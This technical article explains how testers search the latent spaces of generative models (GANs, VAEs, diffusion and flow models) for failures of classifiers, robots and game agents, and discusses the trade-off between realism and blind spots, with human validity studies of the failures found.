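# Searching for agent failures inside a generative model: realism gained and failures missed

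## How failures are searched for through a generative model

Before releasing an AI system, testers run it in a range of scenarios. The system may be an image classifier, a robot controller or a game-playing agent. A scenario is everything the tester sets before or during a test, such as the image, the layout of the room or the behaviour of the people in it. Testers can't try every scenario, so they use automatic search, in which a program proposes a scenario, runs the system on it, usually in simulation, and uses the result to choose the next one. Some of these programs search over the inputs of a generative model instead of searching over scenarios directly. A generative model is a neural network trained on real examples to turn a list of numbers into a new example of the same kind, such as a face, a street or a game level. Testers hope that every candidate scenario will then look roughly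 like the real thing.

### The trouble with random sampling

*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that helps a person cook. The person steams vegetables and empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. A user study finds no problems. The robot is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink, and the user forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks it up, stretches towards the stove, reaches its torque limits and drops the pot of boiling water. The failure requires both the distant stove and the full pot, a combination the user study happened not to include.

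The simplest approach is to draw object positions and human behaviour at random and simulate the results. Many of the resulting scenes are impossible, for example because the pot is beyond the robot's reach or already on the stove, and simulating them can take as much time as simulating realistic ones. Sampling the parameters evenly also doesn't evenly sample the properties a tester cares about. If a program scatters many objects at random, the average distance between them is nearly the same almost every time, so scenes with all the objects crowded together or spread far apart almost never occur.

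*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) compares how much of a scenario space random sampling and quality-diversity search cover. In the scenarios, a robot arm infers which of two bottles a joystick user wants and helps the user reach it. Nine numbers describe each scenario: the coordinates of the bottles and five sideways disturbances in the user's path. Fontaine and Nikolaidis sorted the scenarios into a grid by the distance between the bottles and by how rational the user's steering looked. After 10,000 simulations, random sampling had reached 22.3% of the cells. Quality-diversity search, which keeps the best scenario found in each cell and builds new ones from those, had reached 62.8%. One disturbance out of five can be enough to make a user look irrational, so the random scenarios clustered at that end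 of the grid. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replaced rationality with deviation from the best path, the gap narrowed to 48.4% against 63.0%, so the advantage of quality-diversity search depends a good deal on what the tester decides to measure.

They also tried an ordinary optimiser that searches for the single worst scenario. It covered 24.8% of the first grid. The worst scenario is also rarely interesting, since a user who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way will predictably make the robot fail. The quality-diversity search found a less obvious failure. When one bottle was directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer one even though the simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the farther one. They traced this to the robot's cost function, and reproduced some of the failures on a real robot arm.

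That experiment used no generative model. Its scenes stayed possible because the researchers set limits by hand that kept the bottles within a 25-by-20-centimetre patch of table that the arm could reach. Such limits are easy to write for two bottles but much harder for a cluttered kitchen, and it is unclear how to write them at all for a photograph of a street. The generative model is meant to learn these limits from examples.

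### Four kinds of generator

Testers use four families of generative model. In each, a network called the generator turns an input vector of numbers into a scenario. The space of these vectors is called the latent space.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, 2024). Training penalises bad reconstructions and also pulls the latent vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, so that a vector drawn from that distribution should decode into a plausible new image.

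A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that makes fake examples and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other, and afterwards the developer discards the discriminator. GAN images tend to be sharper than VAE images, but training is unstable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only part of the variety in the data.

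*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images step by step and having a network learn to undo it. To generate an image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt.

Flow models are invertible functions between noise and data, so every image has exactly one latent vector. The vector holds as many numbers as the image, which is 12,288 for the small colour pictures in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Daniels and colleagues, 2019). The current variant, flow matching, learns a continuous path from noise to data. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this path as exactly invertible, unlike the forward noising process of diffusion. In practice, flow and diffusion models have converged,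 and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats them as one family of continuous-time generators.

### One search, step by step

The clearest worked example is old and small. In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on a single level of Super Mario Bros, then used an optimiser to find latent vectors that produced levels with chosen properties. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained on 15 levels and replaced the optimiser with quality-diversity search. They called the problem latent space illumination.

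1. Draw a latent vector: 32 random numbers from the same normal distribution that fed the GAN in training.
2. Generate the scenario. The GAN turns the vector into a level 56 tiles wide and 16 high, with 17 possible types of tile.
3. Run the system. A planning program that won the 2009 Mario AI competition plays the level.
4. Score the run by how far the player got, from 0 to 1.
5. File the result. The program counts the enemies and the "sky tiles" (blocks, coins and other objects above a certain height). These two counts are the measures, and they pick out one cell in a grid of 151 by 26, called the archive. The level goes in if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the level already there.
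6. Perturb. Take a level from the archive, add a little random noise to its latent vector, and go back to step 2.

The search stopped after 10,000 levels. Its goal is to maximise $\sum_i f(z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the latent vector kept in cell $i$, $f$ is the score and an empty cell counts as zero. Filling a new cell and improving an old one both raise the total. CMA-ME, the most successful version in the study, replaces the undirected noise of step 6. It draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards those that fill new cells or improve old ones.

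CMA-ME filled 21.5% of the grid, compared with 11.1% for random latent vectors and 8.0% for an optimiser that maximised only the score. Fontaine and colleagues say random vectors covered little of the grid because they reproduce the tile statistics of the training levels, which occupy a small corner of it. Unlike random sampling, a search targets outputs that the generator would seldom produce by chance. This makes it useful, but it also means that what it finds may not be typical. Some testers restrict the search. Maryam and colleagues, for example, clamp each latent vector to the bounds observed in training, to avoid unrealistic images.

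The score in the Mario study rewards finishing the level, so a tester who wants failures reverses its sign, as Nikolaidis notes in the general formulation. An impossible level then gets the highest score, a problem the original study could partly ignore. Even with a search that rewarded finishing, the best level found in about 24% of the cells that CMA-ME filled was one the player could not finish. Some of those levels may be too hard only for this particular player, while others may have no path through them at all, and the score does not distinguish the two. Volz and colleagues had already suspected that levels requiring many jumps lie close to unplayable levels in the latent space, so a search for harder levels is likely to produce impossible ones.

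A similar problem arises with classifiers. Maryam and colleagues score an image by the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a score below zero means a misclassification. The search can change a handwritten digit so much that a person would no longer read it as a digit, or would read it as a different one, in which case the classifier's new answer is not an error. Human judges do find such invalid tests, and a later section reports how often.

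One remedy, covered later, is to repair the level after the generator has produced it. Another is to change the score. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It runs the robot four times in each scene and gives the scene no credit if all four runs fail. This keeps many impossible scenes from dominating the archive, but it also discards the possible scenes in which the robot fails most reliably. The rule fits the paper's aim of collecting successful runs in hard scenes for training, but it would be an odd one for a safety test. The search doesn't use a generative model either. It varies 25 simulator settings, such as object positions, lighting and camera pose, and repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction.

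Many failures also get the same score, as when a robot runs out of time. If CMA-ME finds five scenarios in a row that score 100 and fall in one empty cell, it records improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and moves away at once. Nikolaidis describes a successor, CMA-MAE, that compares each new scenario's score $f$ with a threshold $t$, which rises gradually by the rule $t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)t + \alpha f$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the same five scenarios count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays longer in a region full of failures but still leaves eventually. Zhao and colleagues use this rule with $\alpha = 0.1$.

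Generators are now much larger than those used for Mario, but the steps of the loop are still recognisably the same. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) uses latent space illumination to benchmark search algorithms on an image GAN whose latent vectors hold 9,216 numbers.

### The argument

The case for searching this way, and the worry about it, fit into two premises and a conclusion.

- Premise 1: a generator's outputs resemble its training data, so the failures found among them are realistic.
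- Premise 2: what the generator cannot output, the search never tests.
- Conclusion: the tester pays for realism with blind spots, meaning valid scenarios that the search cannot reach or almost never reaches.

Testers often state Premise 1 as a selling point. Nikolaidis expects scenarios that match the style of real-world examples, and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly claims that latent search can yield tests close to the training data yet distinct from it. The weak point is the inference marked by "so" in the premise. Training directly rewards resemblance in style, but not whether a scene could happen or whether any player could survive it. A Mario level can have the right style and still be impossible to complete, and the generator of Volz and colleagues sometimes produced broken pipes.

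Premise 2 is nearly true by definition when the tester only searches the generator, so the dispute is over whether anything important lies outside it. Asim and colleagues found a clear example of something that did, although they were reconstructing photographs from incomplete measurements, not testing a system. They trained GANs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which beards, glasses and darker skin are uncommon. One GAN removed a man's glasses and beard from the reconstruction, and a larger one failed completely on darker skin. A test of a face recogniser that used such a generator would be most likely to leave out the people who were already scarce in the data.

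The tools for steering a generator can further narrow the range of images it produces. Weissl and colleagues point out that ControlNet, a common add-on for directing diffusion models, learns from images paired with control signals, so it can only produce tests within the range of those pairs. Their method avoids the need for pairs by fitting the add-on anew for each test.

Either premise can fail without the other. The first fails for the Mario generator, which produces levels that may be unplayable. Its range is no wider as a result, so a tester could find unrealistic failures and still miss failures outside that range. The second fails for flow models. Asim and colleagues credit them with "zero representation error" because they are invertible, which means that every image, even one far from the training data, has a latent vector that produces it. Flow models can therefore produce nonsense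 too, and the search has to favor likely latent vectors to keep its results realistic. A search that strongly favors them will seldom visit unusual images, though it could.

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, is trying to weaken the second premise with broader training data. It says that simulators trained only on a company's own road recordings learn "from limited experience", and it has built its new simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo shows simulated drives past a tornado and an elephant and says the model can simulate situations its fleet never observed. This may well shrink the blind spot, but it also makes the first premise harder to check. A company with no recordings of elephants on the road has little to compare its simulated elephant with, and Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no validity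 study.

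## What a generator can produce, what it finds likely, and what is valid

The argument about blind spots involves four sets of scenarios that testers often treat as one: those the generator can output, those it assigns high probability, those that are valid, and those that occur in deployment.

- The range is the set of everything the generator $G$ can output, $R = \{G(z) : z \in Z\}$, where $Z$ is the set of latent vectors that the search may use. If the tester narrows $Z$, the range can shrink even though the network stays the same.
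- The high-density region is $\{x : p(x) > t\}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability density that the model assigns to scenario $x$, and $t$ is a threshold the tester picks.
- The valid set contains every scenario that a human expert would recognise as belonging to the task. There is no formula for it, so testers ask people or use a proxy.
- The deployment distribution gives the probability with which each scenario arises where the system is used. Software engineers call it the operational profile.

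Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the probability that a system $N$ fails on a random demand as

$$\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O_p(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer and $O_p$ is the deployment distribution. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the system is wrong and 0 otherwise. Neither the range nor the model's density appears in this formula. A tester who uses them is using a stand-in for $O_p$.

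None of the four implies another. The examples below are invented, but each is possible. They involve a program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes and a VAE trained on neat digits from a country where nobody puts a bar through the number seven.

| Scenario | In the range | High density | Valid | Occurs in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blur halfway between 3 and 8 | yes | yes | no | no |
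| A seven with a bar, from a foreign sender | no | no | yes | yes |
| A sloppy but readable 4 from an extreme latent vector | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A digit under a coffee stain that nobody can read | no | no | no | yes |
| A readable 7 built from tiny squares | no | no | yes | no |
| A neat 1 with faint specks from the scanner | no | yes | yes | yes |

Images with scanner specks illustrate the difference between a VAE's density and its decoder's range. The density spreads a little around each image the decoder can produce, so it covers slightly speckled images that the decoder never outputs.

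Published methods often use one of the four as a substitute for another. *SINVAD* (2020), which searches a VAE's latent space for misclassified images, treats every image the VAE can produce as valid, on the grounds that encoding and decoding with the VAE "keeps search within the subset of plausible images". *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses density to test validity, assuming that a trained VAE gives higher density to data like its training data than to unfamiliar data.

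Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) go further in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* and call a network's behaviour outside the data distribution undefined. That is reasonable if the distribution includes everything the system is meant to handle. But they learn the distribution from training images, so a barred seven missing from those images is likely to fall outside the model. Misreading it would then not count as a failure, even if the mistake sent a letter to the wrong town.

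### A toy count

Suppose a task has 1,000 valid scenarios, and the generator can output 800 of them plus 100 invalid ones. The system fails on 40 valid scenarios, 24 of which the generator can output, and on 30 of the invalid outputs. A search that tries every latent vector finds 54 failures. Only 24 of these are on valid scenarios, which is 44% of the failures found and 60% of the system's 40 failures on valid scenarios.

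The generator looks better than either figure suggests, since 89% of its outputs are valid and it covers 80% of the valid set. Both figures are lower because the failures are spread unevenly. The system fails on 30% of the invalid outputs, 3% of the valid outputs and 8% of the valid scenarios that the generator can't produce. I chose these rates for the example, but the pattern is plausible when a system and a generator learn from similar data, because both are then weakest on whatever the data lacked.

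A density threshold changes both percentages. Suppose discarding the less likely outputs removes 25 of the 30 invalid failures and half of the 24 valid ones. The search now reports 17 failures, of which 12 are valid (71%), but finds only 12 of the 40 that matter (30%).

Neither percentage gives the risk in deployment, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs. If all 1,000 valid scenarios are equally common and nothing else occurs, the system fails 4% of the time, and scenarios outside the range account for 1.6 percentage points of that. If the 200 scenarios outside the range instead make up 1% of deployment, and each is equally common, they contribute 0.08 percentage points. The search misses 16 valid failures in both cases.

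Toledo and colleagues take a rule from older work on software verification. A tester needs a model that generates only feasible inputs to ensure that every reported failure is feasible, and one that can generate every feasible input to prove that no failures exist. The toy generator meets neither condition, and real generators rarely come with evidence that they meet either.

### Thin ranges and bridges

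Many generators take far fewer latent numbers as input than they output. Toledo and colleagues trained one on images for a drone controller that turns 512 numbers into a picture of 200 by 200 pixels, or 40,000 numbers. If such a generator is smooth, its range (the set of images it can produce) has zero volume in the space of all images, just as a curve on a page has no area.

We can see why by cutting a $d$-dimensional latent cube into $k^d$ small cubes with sides of length $1/k$. A smooth generator stretches distances within a bounded region by at most a fixed factor, so it maps each small cube into a ball of radius at most $C/k$ for some constant $C$. Each ball in the $n$-dimensional image space has volume at most a constant times $k^{-n}$, so the balls' total volume is at most a constant times $k^{d-n}$. When $d < n$, this bound shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

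Meaningful images presumably fill almost none of the image space either, so the range's zero volume is not a defect in itself. But two thin sets rarely coincide exactly, and a real photograph, with its own sensor noise, almost certainly lies outside the range even if the generator can produce a picture that looks the same. A useful claim about coverage therefore has to be about whether a scenario lies close to the range, which depends on the distance the tester allows. The search can still miss failures within that distance if they depend on tiny pixel changes.

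Continuity adds another constraint. The usual latent space is in one piece, so a straight line connects any two vectors. Take one vector that produces a boot and another that produces a sandal, and move along the line between them. The image changes without a jump, so the range contains an unbroken path from the boot to the sandal. If real boots and real sandals form separate clusters, the generator must either output images in the gap or leave out one of the clusters. (A later section covers evidence that generators do drop parts of their data.)

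The images in the gap may take up so little of the latent space that random sampling almost never produces them. But a search for misclassifications tends to end up there, because the classifier's answer has to change somewhere along the path from boot to sandal, and a score based on the margin between the two answers falls to zero where it does. Toledo and colleagues mention a sandal that looks as if it were printed on a shirt. They suspect that larger latent spaces allow such images, but the image might also lie on a path between sandals and shirts.

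Testers can avoid some bridges by training a separate generator for each class, or by adding a discrete label to the latent vector. Neither method removes bridges between separate clusters within a class, such as sevens with and without a bar. For Mario levels, the argument applies only to the network's numerical output before the program converts it into tiles, because tiles are discrete and can change abruptly.

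### Restricting the search to the range

Toledo and colleagues attach a VAE's decoder $G$ to the front of the network under test $N$, so that the combined network takes a latent vector $z$ and computes $N(G(z))$. Existing tools can then work on the combined network with little change. These include falsifiers, which look for an input that violates a stated property, and verifiers, which can also prove that no such input exists.

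The main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and 20 properties. One property requires that whenever the classifier labels an image "sneaker", it also ranks "sandal" above "shirt". Without the VAE, the four falsifiers returned images that look like random noise, and the three verifiers returned blocky patterns. With the VAE, most of the images somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

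To measure the difference, Toledo and colleagues passed each image through a larger VAE 100 times and averaged its similarity to the reconstructions. The median score rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6. The pictures are more convincing evidence of the difference than this score. The failures found through the small VAE tended to score higher than real test images. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from the data distribution, but it may instead mean that one VAE easily reconstructs the smooth pictures another VAE makes. In that case, the score measures resemblance to VAE output more than validity.

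For some properties, the tools found failures in the original classifier but none through the VAE. Toledo and colleagues argue that those failures are probably invalid, but this inference is weak. The VAE had only two latent variables, so its outputs form a surface in a 784-dimensional space, and a valid failure could easily lie off that surface. Likewise, in the 25 runs where one verifier proved a property with the VAE attached, the proof holds only for inputs on that surface. Toledo and colleagues call for further work on whether the generative model represents the inputs faithfully.

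They also varied the size of the latent space from 1 to 32 numbers. The smallest latent spaces gave the highest similarity scores, mainly because they produced good images with little variety. Larger ones traded some realism for coverage. They gave more failures, and more diverse ones, but somewhat lower similarity scores, and both effects levelled off after about eight numbers.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the thin range by leaving the search in image space. In their approach, a second neural network forms part of the property that the verifier checks. For a car that must brake at stop signs, the second network would be a stop-sign detector. To restrict the check to realistic data, they use an autoencoder $g$, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and demand the property $P$ only where an image is close to its own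 reconstruction:

$$d(x, g(x)) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; P(x, f(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the network under test and $d$ is the largest difference at any pixel. The condition admits the autoencoder's outputs and images near them, so a little sensor noise no longer excludes a photograph. Xie and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.14 on handwritten digits and traffic signs. They tested whether each classifier was always confident on images that met the condition. They had not trained any of the classifiers to have this property, and they found counterexamples for all of them.

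The autoencoder can still misjudge an image, because it may rebuild a meaningless one accurately or an unusual valid one badly. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data from the network under test, to avoid systematic errors. If both networks learned from the same data, the check would be least reliable on cases missing from that data.

### Flow and diffusion models

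Flow models can output any image, so restricting a search to their range excludes almost nothing, and only the density can keep the results realistic. Diffusion models are similar. If the program removes noise by a fixed rule and adds none, the starting noise determines the image, and in the ideal continuous version the map from noise to image is invertible. If the program adds fresh noise at each step, the model in principle gives every image some probability, however small. The density again restricts the search, along with the prompt and any other controls.

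Many image generators, however, run diffusion in a compressed space and use a decoder to produce the pixels. The original Stable Diffusion of 2022 ran diffusion on 16,384 numbers and decoded them into an image of 786,432. The set of images the decoder can produce therefore has zero volume in pixel space, as with a VAE. A tester who varies only the prompt, or only a few control settings, can reach an even smaller set.

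### Clamping and distance

A common way to stay near likely outputs is to clamp each latent number to an interval $[-c, c]$. Toledo and colleagues do this with $c = 5$, which they write covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is right for a single latent number. With 100 of them, the resulting box still contains about 99.994% of a standard Gaussian, so clamping at 5 excludes few of the generator's ordinary samples. A ball of radius 5 would contain only about $10^{-15}$ of the same distribution.

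The box also contains many points far from typical Gaussian samples. In 100 dimensions, its corners are 50 from the origin and a point drawn uniformly from it is about 29 away, whereas Gaussian samples are about 10 away. An optimiser that moves freely inside the box can therefore reach combinations of latent numbers that the generator almost never received in training, even though each number looks ordinary by itself. The same applies to clamping each number to the bounds seen in training, as Maryam and colleagues do.

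A small latent region may not correspond to a small set of images either. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a GAN to examine a braking controller. The GAN generates camera images from the system's state and two latent numbers. Even with both numbers between −0.08 and 0.08, the verifier's bounds on the pixels were far wider than what the camera produces, partly because the latent numbers added variation to the background. The GAN may not produce every image within these outer bounds, but a proof has to cover all of them.

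In a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the origin, yet samples almost never fall near it because there is so little volume there. In two dimensions, the probability of falling within radius $r$ is $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, so the ball that contains 99% of samples has radius $\sqrt{-2 \ln 0.01} \approx 3.03$. In 100 dimensions, that radius is about 11.65, and the ball that contains only 1% of samples has a radius of 8.37, so 98% of samples lie in the shell between them. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$.

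### VeriFlow's density level sets

Even if a latent vector is likely, its output need not be. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, designed a flow model to remove this mismatch. They define the upper density level set as the set of images whose density exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold so that the set has a given probability $q$. For a flow $F$ with latent density $p_B$, the density of an image is

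$$p(x) = \left|\det \frac{\partial F^{-1}}{\partial x}\right| \, p_B(F^{-1}(x)).$$

The determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes space near $x$. In most flows it varies from place to place, so an image with a likely latent vector can have a low density if the flow stretches space there. In VeriFlow it is constant, which means that images and their latent vectors have the same order of density. If the latent density also falls steadily with distance from the origin, the most likely vectors form a ball, and

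$$\mathrm{UDL}(q) = F(\{z : \|z\| < r(q)\}),$$

where $r(q)$ is the distance within which a share $q$ of latent samples falls. Abu Zaid and colleagues mostly measure distance by the sum of absolute values. Such a "ball" has flat faces, which verification tools can express as linear constraints.

A ball is in one piece and the flow is continuous, so each level set is also in one piece. When the real data fall into separate clusters, a level set that covers several of them must also include points in the gaps between them. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow per digit, which avoids the gaps between digits but not those within a digit.

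The experiment used a verifier to try to prove that a classifier of 10 by 10 pixel digits was always confident when it answered 7, or 8. Without the flow model, the verifier could use any greyscale image, and its counterexamples were noise. When it was restricted to the flow model's top 1% level set, the counterexamples resembled a 7 and an 8. A second search covered the tail of the distribution, looking for images on which the classifier was too confident. It found odd but recognisable digits with the flow model and noise without it. The contrast is plain, but it rests on a handful of pictures, and no one counted how many were valid.

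In the same paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues report that even the top 1% set often yields images unlike the data. Solvers tend to return extreme points of the set they search. One option the paper considered was a Laplace distribution. In 100 dimensions, its top 1% set includes every vector whose absolute values sum to less than about 78, so one entry can be almost 78 while the other 99 are zero, although the typical size of an entry is about 1. Abu Zaid and colleagues partly fixed this by using a latent distribution that keeps samples closer to the origin.

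In the 2026 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner tested whether the level sets match the data. They mapped real digits back into the latent space and found that the distances from the origin agreed well with the theory but the directions did not. Only about half of the latent dimensions passed a test for equal numbers of positive and negative values, and the directions failed a test for being evenly spread. They conclude that the level sets cover the real data well but probably also contain images unlike it. Adjusting the radius until the set contains the right share of held-out data does not remove any such images.

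They also used a flow to prove that small changes to any image in a whole region of zeros would not change a classifier's answer. This one proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate checks on single images. But problems with the verification tool limited the region to a small box containing less than 1% of the intended level set.

### When unfamiliar data look likely

All of this relies on the model giving low density to unfamiliar images, which it may not do. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the likelihood of photographs of house numbers. A flow, a VAE and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel all gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's test images. Yet samples from the models did not look like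 house numbers, so high density did not mean that the generator would produce such images.

The result contradicts the assumption behind *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, at least for some pairs of datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the effect even in flows with a constant determinant. They suggested that it occurs because the pixels of the house numbers have a similar average to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less, which places the house numbers nearer the middle of the learned distribution.

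*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà et al., 2020) found that simple images, which compress well, tend to receive high likelihoods whatever they show. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes this failure to flows learning how neighbouring pixels relate more than what the image depicts. Those pixel relationships are similar across many kinds of image.

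Another account, based on the Gaussian shell, is that an image can have high density and still be untypical, so a tester should look for typical density instead of high density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute this and consider errors in the estimated density a more plausible cause. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that density can be very high in a region so thin that its total probability is negligible. That would explain why the models never generate the images to which they assign such high density, and it suggests checking the local dimension of the data along with the likelihood.

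These accounts overlap, and a tester can see the danger without choosing between them. A filter that keeps only high-density scenes may favour plain, smooth ones over cluttered ones, and a driving system is more likely to miss a pedestrian on a cluttered street.

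## Do failures found inside the generator remain valid?

Premise 1 was that failures found through a generator are realistic because its outputs resemble its training data. Several research groups have tested part of this claim by showing people images that a classifier failed on and asking what they see. The share of reported failures that people confirm ranges from 4% to 100%, depending on the generator, the task and how the search moves through the latent space.

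### Validity, realism and label preservation

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. When generating pizza images, one tool they tested sometimes produced incoherent patchworks, which were invalid because people didn't recognise them as any real object.

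An input can be valid without being realistic. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people may still recognise as an animal.

An image can also be valid and look real but no longer match its original label. The same tool started from a house number 5 and changed it until the classifier stopped labelling it 5. The result looks like a real house number, but people read it as a 1. If the classifier also labelled it 1, it was right. The tool still reports a failure because it uses 5 as the correct label. Testers rely on label preservation, the assumption that the changes do not alter the correct label, because nobody has labelled the new images.

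A reported failure is a mistake by the classifier only if the image is valid and still matches its label. Realism is a separate property, and neither of the two largest human studies assessed it.

### Valid images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of an existing image. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points. The other two use a generative model. Sinvad adds a random number to one entry of the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's first layers.

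The classifiers read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), and photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus could not be used on photographs because it has no way to represent them. To limit computing time, all searches started from one class per task, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet.

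Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people judged each image. For the digits, they chose one of the ten digits or answered that the image showed none. Each survey contained one obvious image to catch people who weren't paying attention. Riccio and Tonella then dropped every image on which the two people disagreed about validity. The table compares the two latent-space tools with DLFuzz.

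| Task | Tool | Images agreed on | Valid, of those agreed on | Kept their label, of the valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Sinvad | 96 of 100 | 100% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 99% | 54% |
| | DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 100% | 99% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 74 of 100 | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 81% | 46% |
| | DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 96% | 50% |
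| ImageNet pizzas | Sinvad | 10 of 20 | 60% | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |
| | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100% | 95% |

On handwritten digits, nearly all the images that the latent-space tools produced were recognisable digits, but over 40% were no longer 5s. On house numbers, the assessors agreed that 67 of Sinvad's images were valid, but only about 6 of those still showed a 5. The assessors therefore confirmed about 6 of the 100 failures that Sinvad reported, and the 26 disputed images might add a few more.

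DLFuzz, a pixel-level tool, makes changes that are usually too slight to notice, which explains why 96 to 100% of its images were valid. Yet only half of its valid house numbers kept their label, which is odd because faint noise can't turn a 5 into another digit. Part of the loss probably comes from the photographs themselves, which are small and blurry and often include a neighbouring digit, so people may misread them even unaltered. The size of this effect is hard to judge without a baseline for unaltered house numbers. DLFuzz's result can serve as a rough baseline, and compared with it, Feature Perturbations did about as well and Sinvad did much worse.

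The pixel-level tools keep their images valid by staying close to ones the tester already has. Riccio and Tonella note that this may leave many valid regions untested, and that generative tools produce more novel images.

The ImageNet results are easier to compare because Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both used BigGAN, a large GAN for photographs. The assessors accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations, but only 6 of the 10 Sinvad images on which they agreed. Sinvad changes only the latent vector, so even its invalid images lie in the generator's range. Feature Perturbations changes values inside the generator, so its images may lie outside that range. Riccio and Tonella suspect that it did better because it keeps those values within the bounds seen in training, while Sinvad doesn't. If they are right, staying within those bounds can matter more for validity than staying in the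 range. But the samples are very small, and a 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%.

### The true-failure yield

Differences between whole tools are hard to interpret because each combines its own generator with its own search. Maryam and colleagues ran the same search algorithm with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas).

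For each combination, they generated 100 starting images and discarded those the classifier already got wrong. Starting from each remaining image, the search mutated and recombined a population of 25 latent vectors for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first misclassification. The study involved 364 people, again two per image.

Maryam and colleagues report validity as a share of all misclassified images, and label preservation as a share of the valid ones. A tester with a list of reported failures needs to know how many pass both checks. This is the true-failure yield:

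$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{misclassified images that are valid and kept their label}}{\text{all reported misclassifications}}.$$

The table gives the yield for the larger of the two mutation steps they tried, computed from their published counts.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
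| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The fifteen cells total 363 confirmed failures out of 1,104, or 33%. The rest were lost either because the image was invalid or because its label had changed. Of the VAE's 99 handwritten digits, 73 were valid and 36 of those kept their label. Of the diffusion model's 95 house numbers, only 22 were valid and 4 of those kept their label. All 73 of its pizzas were valid, and 63 of those kept their label.

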